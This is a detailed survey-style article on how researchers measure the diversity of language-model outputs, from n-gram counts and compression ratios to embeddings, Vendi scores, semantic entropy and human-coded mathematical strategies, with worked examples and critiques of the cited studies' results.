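"Solve the equation by factoring" and "Check the result by substituting" share no bigrams, yet both consist of a verb, article, noun, preposition and another verb form, in that order. A model that builds every sentence this way sounds formulaic, but distinct-2 does not detect this repetition.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) finds repeated grammatical patterns by replacing each word with a tag for its part of speech. A template is a sequence of four to eight tags that recurs at least a set number of times across the texts. The compression ratio of the tags, instead of the words, gives a single score for this repetition.

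### Which scores agree

Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared the main lexical scores on news articles and on summaries of them written by people and by six models. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with the other scores based on n-gram counts and was much faster to compute. They estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for a collection of about 50,000 instructions.

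Two scores, self-repetition and self-BLEU, added information. Self-repetition, which counts how often a text's four-word phrases occur in other texts, correlated only moderately with the other scores. Self-BLEU correlated weakly with the compression ratio. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting both scores together with the compression ratios of the words and of the part-of-speech tags. The tag-based ratio showed the most differences between human and model summaries.

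The case for self-BLEU is weaker than the low correlation suggests, because the score barely varies and so cannot correlate strongly with anything. On one dataset, it was 0.003 or less for seven of the nine sources of text, and 0.036 and 0.047 for the other two, both models. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, every source scored 0 or 0.001.

Length distorted the other comparisons. The human-written articles, which averaged 452 words, looked more repetitive than GPT-4's 55-word summaries, with a compression ratio of 2.62 against 2.36. After truncation, the articles looked slightly less repetitive, at 2.27 against 2.29. Truncation discards any repetition late in a text, and researchers have to redo it whenever a new model produces shorter answers. Shaib and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report text length with every diversity score.

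A separate set of essays avoided the problem because each was about 370 words long. By every score, the essays that people wrote alone were more diverse than those written with a model's help. But Shaib and colleagues did not collect human judgements of diversity, so the study shows which scores agree with one another but not which match what readers notice.

Machine-written text usually compresses more than human text, but in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), gzip compressed it less, even though it was easier for GPT-2 to predict. Both results are possible because a language model can predict a common phrase the first time it appears, whereas gzip saves space only when something recurs within the text it is compressing.

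### One prompt or many

Each summary in the comparison by Shaib and colleagues was about a different article, which helps explain why self-BLEU was so low. Guo and colleagues use the term across-input diversity for variation among answers to many prompts, with one answer per prompt. Per-input diversity is variation among several answers to the same prompt, such as those in a response set.

Diversity across prompts can differ greatly from diversity among responses to the same prompt. A model that has memorised one solution to each of a thousand problems produces varied output across the problems but repeats the same solution every time it is given a particular problem. Another model might use several methods on each problem but open every solution with the same sentence.

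Distinct-2 scores from the two settings are not comparable either. *Loyal Agents* (2026) treats a score of just over 0.22 as a sign of variety in a large collection of user queries. In *TalkMatrix* (2026), which scores six short dialogues at a time, a random selection reaches 0.964 and the proposed method reaches 0.970. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to detect an improvement.

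*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures diversity across 16 answers to each prompt. On a story-writing task, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a model trained to reason, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model uses varied phrasing for much the same content. Part of the rise in EAD could instead come from less repetition within each story, since EAD also counts such repetition and base models are prone to it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tests that vary form and content separately.

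### What the counts are good for

Lexical scores detect repetition well and take very little computation, even over millions of answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) used them to help explain why models did better on translation tests they had written themselves. Low type-token ratios revealed source texts that had degenerated into repetition. The model that had produced such a text translated it better than other models did, which inflated its score on its own test.

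This example also supports the main argument for simple counts. A model judge may be biased towards certain styles or its own output, and the reasons for its scores are hard to inspect. A type-token ratio avoids these biases, and anyone can trace a low score to the phrases that caused it. Anyone with the same texts and settings can also reproduce the score exactly, provided the software is sound. However, *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that the official self-BLEU program compared a model's texts with one another only in the first evaluation of a run.

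Counts avoid a judge's bias but have biases of their own. Distinct-n systematically favours models that write briefly or vary their notation, and self-BLEU can penalise a specialised subject. In *Loyal Agents*, queries about financial advice scored slightly higher on self-BLEU because terms such as "annual fee" have to recur. Counts are also easy to check, but they don't measure strategy. Anyone can verify that answers 1 and 3 share seven bigrams, but a reader needs some knowledge of algebra to see that one factors the equation and the other draws a graph.

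## Comparing meanings with embeddings

Semantic measures compare the meanings of answers instead of counting shared words. Most compare embeddings computed by an encoder network. A good encoder places a paraphrase close to the original even when the two share few words.

### Average distance

The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|).

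It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. The mean pairwise cosine distance of a response set is the average over all pairs of its n answers:

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)].

Embeddings measure similarity of meaning by degree, and the result depends on how developers trained the encoder. Many encoders learn from pairs of sentences that people have scored for similarity, so it is hard to predict how they will compare two long proofs.

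The average distance is the most common embedding measure. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, changing one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how different the categories were. Several measures detected all three changes better than the average distance did. The best overall was Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network built from the embeddings. The categories in the real texts were Wikipedia topics, so the benchmark shows which measures can tell topics apart in large collections, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would compare sixteen answers to one question.

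### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. They put the similarity of every pair into an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. These show how the set's content divides among independent directions. They are never negative and add up to 1, so the entropy formula applies to them as it does to probabilities:

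VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is n if the answers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same.

Suppose a model gives four metaphors for time, two comparing it to a river and two to a pickpocket. In an idealised case, pairs with the same metaphor have a similarity of 1 and other pairs have a similarity of 0. The eigenvalues of K/4, where K is the similarity matrix, are then ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is 2. If the model instead gives four different metaphors and every pair has a similarity of ⅓, the eigenvalues are ½, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅙, and the score is 3.46. The mean pairwise distance is ⅔ in both cases, so it cannot distinguish two repeated ideas from four related ones.

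The average distance also levels off as the number of ideas grows. If a large response set divides evenly among m unrelated ideas, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from four ideas to eight raises it from 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order q:

VS_q = (Σᵢ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The original Vendi score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare content. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.60 at order 0.5, 1.38 at order 1 and 1.11 at infinite order. Researchers therefore have to report the order, as well as the similarity function, which determines what counts as the same. The score compares meanings if that function uses embeddings, but is another measure of wording if it uses n-gram counts.

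### Grouping by mutual entailment

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 to estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer, uses a stricter definition of sameness. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go in the same group if a trained classifier judges that each entails the other. "The flight leaves at nine in the morning" entails "The flight leaves in the morning", but the second doesn't entail the first, so these answers belong to different groups.

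The score is the entropy over the groups. If ten answers form groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90 nats and the effective number of meanings is about 2.5. The original method weights the answers by the model's probabilities instead of counting them.

Mutual entailment works well for short factual answers, where two answers mean the same thing if they make the same claim, but it works badly for stories. Two stories rarely entail each other, so 16 stories would form 16 groups, and the entropy would reach its maximum of log 16 even if the plots were nearly the same.

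### Testing the measures on sets that people wrote

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tests whether diversity measures can distinguish responses that vary in content from responses that vary only in wording. Crowdworkers read a prompt and wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The same workers then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times without changing its content. For a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, one set with varied content included "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", while a set of rephrasings included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

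Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. For each measure, the researchers then found the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of set, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
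|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings clearly did better than word counts, and people did better than embeddings, though by only two points on replies. All the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same sets they scored.

The design did not hold form entirely constant. Distinct-n measures only wording, yet it sorted 77% of the story sets correctly, so the sets with varied content must also have varied more in wording. Tevet and Berant acknowledge that changing content without changing form is almost impossible, so they built a larger collection of 6,000 sets and selected 3,000 in which distinct-n was uncorrelated with content diversity. All the neural measures did substantially worse on this subset. For replies, the best one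 had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the type of set, compared with 0.7 for human ratings.

In another experiment, language models wrote the responses and the researchers varied the temperature. This time distinct-n tracked temperature as well as or better than every other measure, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. People had earlier been the best at detecting differences in content, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes form. Their models were GPT-2 and others of its generation, which often produced broken sentences at high temperatures.

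### Paraphrases and nonsense

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, had three language models write sets of four sentences from short lists of concepts, such as walk, dog, take, park and couple. They then made less diverse versions by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others, and low-quality versions by asking for nonsense or shuffling the words. The average scores for GPT-4-turbo's sentences were as follows.

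| Set | Mean cosine distance (× 100) | Vendi score, order 0.5 | Chamfer distance (× 100) | Entropy of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four original sentences | 26.8 | 2.67 | 20.1 | 9.52 |
| Three sentences, one of them paraphrased | 22.0 | 2.35 | 12.4 | 9.42 |
| Two sentences, each paraphrased once | 20.0 | 2.08 | 3.1 | 9.60 |
| Two sentences, one paraphrased twice | 17.5 | 2.08 | 9.5 | 9.66 |
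| Nonsensical sentences | 42.0 | 2.59 | 35.2 | 9.12 |
| Original sentences with shuffled words | 27.6 | 2.72 | 21.3 | 10.23 |

The mean cosine distance fell steadily as paraphrases replaced new content. The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour. It fell almost to zero when every sentence had a paraphrase in the set, then rose again when one sentence had none. The entropy of word pairs ended higher than it began, although Zhang and colleagues write that every measure fell. Self-BLEU detected the loss of diversity on average, but its scores for original and paraphrased sets overlapped heavily.

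Nonsense raised the mean cosine distance by more than half, so a model can score as more diverse on an embedding measure because its sentences make no sense.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, the embedding measures agreed with GPT-4o in 76% to 81% of comparisons and the form-based measures in 48% to 64%. Much of that gap came from low-quality text. On those sets, self-BLEU over three-word phrases agreed with GPT-4o only 28% of the time, far below chance, while mean cosine distance agreed 81% of the time. On well-written sets the two measures were about level, at 74% and 72%. The order-0.5 Vendi score, computed from embeddings, had similar agreement on both kinds of set, at 80% and 81%. For sentences by the two smaller models, mean cosine distance still agreed with GPT-4o more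 often than self-BLEU on well-written sets, by 3 and 8 percentage points.

The researchers only compared sets of the same quality, so an embedding measure could rank two nonsensical sets correctly and still score both as more diverse than a sensible one. Using GPT-4o as the judge also favours measures of content, because the researchers instructed it to reward different perspectives and not to count nonsense as diversity. Five people chose the same set as GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average, but all 70 pairs they saw were well written, so the result for low-quality text has no direct human check.

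### Quality as a confound

A weak model can look diverse because its failures differ from one another. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore count only differences among usable outputs, which they call effective semantic diversity. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specified the format of the input but not what the program should compute, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all the tests.

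The simplest version of the score is the number of different valid behaviours divided by 32. A model with 10 valid programs that all behave differently scores 0.31. A model with 28 valid programs but only 14 different behaviours scores 0.44, even though half of its valid programs are repeats.

Shypula and colleagues compared preference-tuned models, which developers train to produce answers that people or reward models prefer, with models that had only learned from example answers. On programming prompts, the preference-tuned models' embedding diversity was 1.86 standard deviations lower, but their effective semantic diversity was 0.77 standard deviations higher. Their valid programs were more repetitive, but their effective semantic diversity was higher because more of their programs worked. On creative writing prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity, preference-tuned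 models also had higher effective diversity.

The result matters to someone who wants as many different working programs as possible from 32 attempts. But the score rises with the success rate, as does the effective entropy that Fu and colleagues proposed, so the result does not show that preference tuning widens the range of good answers. The comparison among valid programs suggests that preference tuning narrows it.

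The main comparisons used a pairwise version of the score, which counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. If 16 of 32 programs crash and the other 16 behave identically, 256 of the 496 pairs count as different, for a score of 0.52. If all 32 were valid and behaved identically, the score would be zero. Some of the advantage over models with very few valid programs could therefore come from mixing valid programs with invalid ones.

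Poor quality can also distort human ratings of diversity. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low ratings to varied sets of bad responses. They therefore had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

The same bias may appear in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), which compares three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories. DDPO produced the largest mean cosine distance, 0.236, slightly above the 0.226 of the paper's own method, DivLM. But fewer than 2% of DDPO's stories were complete. When people rated sets of five stories on a five-point scale, DDPO received 1.79 for quality and 2.95 for diversity, while DivLM received 4.02 and 3.87. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that the poor writing lowered DDPO's diversity ratings. Readers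 may instead have noticed a real lack of variety, since a model judge also found fewer genres and styles in DDPO's stories. Separating the two explanations would require stories with the same content written well and badly.

The same study shows that a larger cosine distance does not necessarily mean more of the variety readers want. The researchers trained another version of DivLM with cosine distance as the diversity reward. Its cosine distance rose to 0.230, about the same as DivLM's, but it scored 0.24 for variety in style, compared with 0.64 for DivLM and 0.29 for the original model.

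Comparing equal numbers of acceptable answers, as Fu and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. Equal numbers also matter for the Vendi score because it cannot exceed the number of answers in the set.

### More words without more meanings

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model talked to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The researchers ran 15 such conversations with five models and computed an embedding for every ten rounds. The number of different words kept growing, but the meaning changed little. The average cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.192. In Reddit discussions of matching topic and length, the distance was 0.14 higher.

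The contrast between words and meanings is less striking than it sounds, because a running total of different words can never fall. Changes in temperature provide better evidence. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew 36-fold, while the semantic distance between separate conversations dropped from 0.45 to 0.02. Quality may again be part of the explanation, since text sampled at a temperature of 2 is often gibberish, and an encoder may give all gibberish similar embeddings.

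None of the 13 kinds of intervention tested reliably restored coherent variety. Training with a reward for diversity increased the distance between conversations, but only because each conversation degenerated into repeating a different nonsensical sequence.

### Agreement between kinds of measure

*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He et al., 2026) compared embedding distances, n-gram overlap and a model judge's ratings on 5,809 sets of ten responses. The sets came from 60 combinations of three models, four datasets and five sampling methods. When diversity scores were averaged within each combination, the embedding scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the judge's scores, and the n-gram scores had one of 0.55. For individual sets, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.39. When two kinds of measure ranked the five sampling methods, they agreed on the order of about four out of five pairs of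 methods.

The drop was much steeper for novelty, which Chen and colleagues define as a response's distance from the nearest of ten ordinary responses by the same model. The correlation between embeddings and the judge was 0.91 for the averages and 0.79 for individual responses, but only 0.38 among ten responses to the same prompt. Embeddings and the judge largely agreed on which prompts led to unusual responses, but much less on which response to a given prompt was most unusual.

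Each measure ranked the 60 combinations almost identically on two random halves of the prompts, so random error does not explain the disagreement. But a consistent measure can still be wrong, and the judge is not a reliable standard either. Five judge models agreed only weakly on diversity, and the one used for the main results gave ratings 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. The choice of encoder also mattered, as the correlation with the judge's average diversity ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.67 across three encoders.

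None of these measures reliably shows whether one particular response set is more diverse than another. A comparison of two sampling methods is therefore safer when it averages over many prompts and several kinds of measure agree.

### Why meaning is not strategy

All solutions to a mathematics problem share its topic, its quantities and usually its final answer, and an embedding mostly reflects this shared content. Chen and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems. The mean cosine distance was 0.071 with one system prompt and only 0.101 with ten prompts selected to produce different behaviour. These small distances reflect differences in notation and style as well as any difference in method.

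Embedding distance can make two paraphrases of one method look more diverse than two different methods. Suppose, using invented proportions, that topic accounts for 90% of an embedding's squared length, notation and style for 6% and method for 4%, each in independent directions. Two solutions on the same topic with the same notation and style but unrelated methods have a similarity of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04. If they instead share a method but have unrelated notation and style, the distance is 0.06. Lee and colleagues found this kind of error with two solutions that both used the discriminant.

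The Vendi score has the same weakness because it uses the same similarities. If sixteen solutions share identical notation and eight use each method, the eigenvalues are 0.98 and 0.02 and the score is 1.10 rather than 2. Subtracting the average embedding of many solutions to the problem would remove the shared topic, but notation would still outweigh method by six to four.

Mutual entailment fails for a different reason. Both ways of counting the cube towers give 1,260, so the semantic entropy of the final answers is zero whichever method the model uses. Comparing complete solutions does not help, because every step of a correct solution follows from the problem itself, and so strictly speaking any two correct solutions entail each other. A real classifier may still separate solutions that use different methods because they mention different steps, but it could separate two write-ups of the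 same method for the same reason.

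## Human judgements of whether two solutions use the same method

Researchers test automatic measures of strategy against people's judgements of whether two solutions use the same method. People need a definition of "same method" to make these judgements, and researchers have used different definitions.

### Two definitions of a different method

Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

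- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structural set-up, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as placing a figure on coordinate axes or reasoning from its lengths and angles

Yang and colleagues define a strategy as a family of solutions that share a decisive move, the step that determines the form of the argument. The move may be the insight that starts the solution or a late step that completes the proof. Solutions that differ only in algebra, order of calculation or explanation count as the same strategy. Coders define the families separately for each problem, so "casework" may mean different things in different problems.

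The second definition draws on the work of Roza Leikin, who studies flexibility and creativity in mathematics education. According to a passage quoted in *The state of South African mathematics education*, Leikin holds that solutions can differ in how they represent a concept, in the definitions or theorems they use, and in the branch of mathematics or even the school subject their tools come from. To study such differences, education researchers give students problems with several solutions. *Using Multiple Solution Tasks for the Evaluation of Students' Problem-Solving Performance* scores creativity in geometry by fluency, flexibility and originality, which are roughly how many solutions there are, how much they differ and how rare they are.

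The two definitions can give different counts for the same problem. For the cube towers, Yang and colleagues list two strategies: a bijection, or one-to-one matching, with arrangements of all nine cubes, and casework by the colour of the missing cube. Their notes for coders also place generating functions under casework. In that method, each colour has its own polynomial, and the answer is 8! times the coefficient of x⁸ in

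(1 + x + x²/2!)(1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3!)(1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + x⁴/4!).

Only three combinations of terms produce x⁸. They contribute 280, 420 and 560, the same numbers as the three cases, so there is a good argument for calling this the same strategy in algebraic form. But multiplying polynomials is a different tool from listing cases, so an annotator using Lee and colleagues' definition could call it a third approach and GPT-5.4's subtraction method a fourth.

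*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses an even finer definition. Its instructions to a model judge also count solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ in intermediate steps crucial to the result. Under that rule, two solutions that use the discriminant with different algebra could be two strategies, whereas Lee and colleagues count them as one.

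Wagner (2026) argues in *This proof which is not one* that mathematicians have no agreed test either. One of his examples is the identity 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n². A picture can prove it by showing L-shaped strips of 3, 5, 7 and more blocks wrapped around a single block, with each strip completing a larger square. A proof by induction adds 2n − 1 to (n − 1)² and gets n². This is the same step as adding a strip in the picture, but the square is no longer visible. Wagner finds reasonable arguments both for and against calling the two proofs the same.

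Experts also disagree about whether two proofs in research mathematics are the same. In 2012, critics challenged a 1996 proof of Arnold's conjecture, a result in geometry, and two mathematicians then published a revised proof. An author of the original considered the changes minor technicalities, while others thought they were too substantial to dismiss. Wagner concludes that proofs are more or less alike depending on the context. If so, labelling two proofs "same" or "different" reduces a difference of degree to two options. Researchers can check whether people apply a definition consistently, but there is no true number of strategies to compare their answers with.

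### How often annotators agree

Lee and colleagues collected labels for 80 pairs of correct solutions written by three base models, with four pairs for each of 20 competition problems from the MATH collection. The 17 annotators were volunteer graduate students, all with a degree in an engineering-related field. Two annotators independently judged each pair, and they agreed on 64 pairs (80%).

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The researchers had chosen the pairs so that, by their own reading, half used the same approach and half did not. Two annotators who guessed at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

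κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. With observed agreement of 80% and chance agreement of 50%, kappa is 0.6.

Agreement was also much higher for intermediate algebra (91%) than for geometry and for counting and probability (67%, or a kappa of about 0.33). These percentages imply about 44 pairs from algebra and 36 from the other two areas together, so the figures for each area are rough. Even the overall figure of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 87%, and the true uncertainty is larger because pairs from the same problem are not independent.

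The selection of pairs probably made the task easier than judging solutions drawn at random. The researchers kept a problem only if they could find two clear pairs of each kind among one model's solutions, which tends to exclude problems where the boundary is hard to draw. The researchers, who also wrote the definition, settled the 16 disagreements themselves, so a fifth of the final labels depend on their judgement.

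### Shared text and paraphrase

Lee and colleagues compared these labels with two common measures, bigram distance and the cosine distance between embeddings. Both measures gave some large distances to pairs with the same approach and some small distances to pairs with different approaches. The researchers trace these errors to two confounds.

One is shared scaffolding, the text that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as the restated problem, common set-up steps and the format of the final answer. To measure it, the researchers find the share p(w) of a problem's correct solutions that contain each word w. A solution with T words then has the scaffolding score

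r = (1/T) Σ p(w),

where the sum runs over all its words, including repeats. If a word appears in every solution it contributes 1, and if it appears in half of them it contributes 0.5. A problem's score is the average over its solutions, and the median across the 20 problems was 61.2%.

Both measures were much worse at separating the two kinds of pair on problems with above-median scores. Shared set-up is a plausible reason, since it leaves less of the text to reflect the approach. But ordinary words such as "the" also raise the score, and so does a shared method. For example, if nearly all solutions to a problem use the discriminant, "discriminant" counts as scaffolding. With only ten problems in each half, these explanations are hard to separate.

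The other confound is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote each solution three times without changing its approach. The lightest rewrites changed only local wording or notation, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These changes alone pushed pairs with the same approach further apart than the original pairs with different approaches. Also changing the overall presentation, for example from compact to verbose, added little to the distance.

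The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the researchers compared rewritten same-approach pairs with different-approach pairs in their original form. Rewriting both kinds would have increased both sets of distances. The experiment therefore shows that a change of notation can affect distance more than a change of method does, but not how often this happens when a model answers the same question several times.

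### Adding one more approach

A measure might misjudge individual pairs of solutions and still rank whole response sets correctly. To test this, Lee and colleagues had a language model sort correct solutions by approach, then built pairs of sets in which one set had exactly one more approach than the other. They counted how often each measure gave the higher diversity score to the set with more approaches, which random guessing would do half the time.

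Five measures were tested: bigram distance, self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations and a step-by-step comparison of reasoning. All five did well at comparing a set of solutions that used one approach with a set that used two. They did much worse at comparing two approaches with three, or three with four. The pattern was the same for solutions from three base models and for a harder set of olympiad problems. Changing the embedding model didn't help, even with two encoders designed for computer code.

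Part of this drop follows from averaging. Each set had four solutions, spread as evenly as possible across the approaches, so the pairs that differ in approach are easy to count.

| Comparison | Solutions per approach, less diverse set | Solutions per approach, more diverse set | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 4 | 2 + 2 | 0 of 6, then 4 of 6 |
| Two approaches or three | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 of 6, then 5 of 6 |
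| Three approaches or four | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 of 6, then 6 of 6 |

Going from one approach to two changes four of the six pairs, but each later step changes only one. If a change of approach adds the same amount on average to the distance between two solutions, the difference to detect is four times as large in the first comparison as in each of the other two. A measure that responded only to the approach would still be right every time, but one that also responds to notation can easily miss the smaller difference.

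Lee and colleagues also tested three of the measures on single pairs, which avoids the averaging. The measures were about as accurate as in the easiest comparison of sets, and results varied widely between problems. Embedding distance was the weakest for all three base models, and bigram distance was the best for two of them. Tevet and Berant had found the opposite for story endings and replies, where embeddings clearly beat word counts. The order may have reversed because a new mathematical method often brings new terms, which bigrams capture directly.

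The tests of sets also depend on the language model that did the sorting, since people labelled only the original 80 pairs.

### The choice of problems

People can only find several methods if the problem allows them, so Lee and colleagues first filtered their problems. They dropped those that the small model Qwen3-4B rarely solved or solved with very short solutions. GPT-5.2 then proposed four approaches to each remaining problem, and Qwen3-4B tried each approach eight times. Lee and colleagues kept a problem if GPT-5.2 judged that at least three of the approaches that had led to a correct answer were distinct.

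Only 9 of the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in GSM8K (0.7%) passed the filter, compared with 32.9% of problems in MATH and 48.6% in the harder OlympiadBench. A low strategy count on school arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks flexibility, and the average count over unfiltered problems depends on how many of them have only one reasonable solution.

Whether a problem passes the filter depends on the models as well as the problem, because an approach counts only if GPT-5.2 proposes it and Qwen3-4B can carry it out. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-4B with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, they found 30 problems that passed after failing the original filter. The human annotators saw only problems from the original filtered set, so they never saw problems whose alternative methods were too hard for Qwen3-4B.

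### A human list of strategies

Yang and colleagues took their 80 problems from the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, three American school competitions, and the human solutions from the online community Art of Problem Solving (AoPS). The problems cover algebra, combinatorics, geometry, number theory and probability, and the number of posted solutions per problem ranges from one to many. Human coders identified 217 strategies, an average of 2.71 per problem, and found only one strategy for 13 of the problems.

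Two pairs of coders independently sorted the solutions to 30 of the problems. They agreed 93.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.865. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much lower agreement among Lee and colleagues' annotators, because they measure something different. The coders used different names for strategies, so the researchers first matched the strategies to common slots, then checked whether each coder had marked each slot as present or absent. This matching may already have removed some disagreement over how finely to divide the solutions.

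Empty slots also raise the agreement figure. Each problem had six slots (180 in total), more than twice the average number of strategies, so many of the agreements must be on slots that neither coder filled. If the coders filled about 45% of the slots, as the final average suggests, they agreed on about 86% of the slots that at least one of them filled.

In the published examples, strategies are defined more narrowly for some problems than for others. One problem requires the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289, which is 17². A solver can find the four remainders that work for 17 (2, 8, 9 and 15) and extend each to 289. The human list has separate entries for expanding (a + 17k)⁴ and for applying Hensel's lemma, a general theorem about such extensions. Both lead to the same linear equation for k, so this distinction is much finer than those drawn for the cube problem, where subtraction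 and casework share a label.

In another problem, the task is to find the area where two triangles inside a hexagon overlap. Splitting the region into simpler shapes and transforming the whole figure into an easier one are separate strategies on the list. One of GPT-5.4's two solutions subtracts three corner triangles from a larger triangle, and the other adds three triangles to a central one. The coders labelled the second solution a transformation, although it uses only similar triangles and symmetry and never transforms the figure. A stricter reader would label both solutions as splitting and count one strategy instead of two.

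In a third case, a solution was counted as new in the final coding even though it was described there as similar to a strategy on the list. One reason given was that the solution showed more mathematical creativity, which is not part of the definition of a decisive move.

### What four models found

Yang and colleagues asked each model once for a single solution and once for several strategies. Two language models coded the results against the human list, and people settled the 184 disagreements among 924 codings. In the table, a problem counts as correct under the second request if at least one solution reached the right answer.

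| Model | Correct, one solution requested | Correct, several requested | Valid strategies | Of these, on the human list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 100% | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 86.2% | 110 | 100 |

The models differ far more in the number of strategies than in single-solution accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to the range of methods a model can produce. Some of the gap in strategy counts still reflects mistakes, because a problem without a correct solution adds nothing to the count. Claude solved 76 problems when asked for one solution and 69 when asked for several.

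Coding errors limit how precisely the models can be ranked. When people reviewed a sample of 261 solutions on which the two AI coders had agreed, they chose the same strategy as the AI coders 84.7% of the time, so about one agreed label in seven might change under human review. The difference between 152 and 151 is therefore too small to be meaningful, but coding errors probably can't explain the difference between 184 and 110.

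The shortfall was largest in geometry, where Gemini found an average of 0.88 fewer strategies per problem than the human list contains. In probability, it found slightly more strategies than the list contains. The geometry problems had no diagrams, so difficulty reading images does not explain the result, although a solver may still need to picture the figure.

Leikin's framework distinguishes the solutions that one person finds unaided from the collective solutions of a group. The human list is collective, so pooling the four models gives a fairer comparison. Together, the models found 225 strategies, slightly more than the 217 on the human list. They found 175 of the human strategies and missed 42, and they also found 50 valid strategies that were not on the list.

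### What "new" means

The 50 additional strategies are new only relative to AoPS. In one problem, a player tosses a coin eight times, moving one step right for heads and one step left for tails, and the task is to find the probability that the player reaches position 4 at some point. The human list has four ways to count the successful sequences. Gemini used a fifth, the reflection principle, which matches each path that reaches 4 and ends below it with a path that ends above it. There are 9 paths that end above 4 and 28 that end on it, so 2 × 9 + 28 = 46 of the 256 paths succeed, which gives a probability of 23/128.

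The coders correctly labelled this solution as new to the list, but it uses the reflection principle, a standard textbook method for random walks. People who post competition solutions have reason to choose quick methods that students can understand rather than post every method they know. A model trained mainly on university textbooks might therefore appear more original than one trained on competition forums, even if both can use the same number of methods.

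New strategies were also more common on problems with few listed human strategies. The 13 problems with only one human strategy account for 15 of the 50 new strategies, more than twice the rate per problem on the rest of the benchmark. Some of these 13 problems may have had few posted solutions.

A model could recover a strategy on a public list from memory, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The competition problems and their AoPS solutions are available online, so the models may have seen them in training.

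### Repertoire and default behaviour

The strategy counts measure the range of strategies a model can produce, but they also partly reflect how long it continued, because the prompt defined a distinct strategy without saying how many to give. A model that stopped after two valid strategies had followed the instructions even if it could have produced a third.

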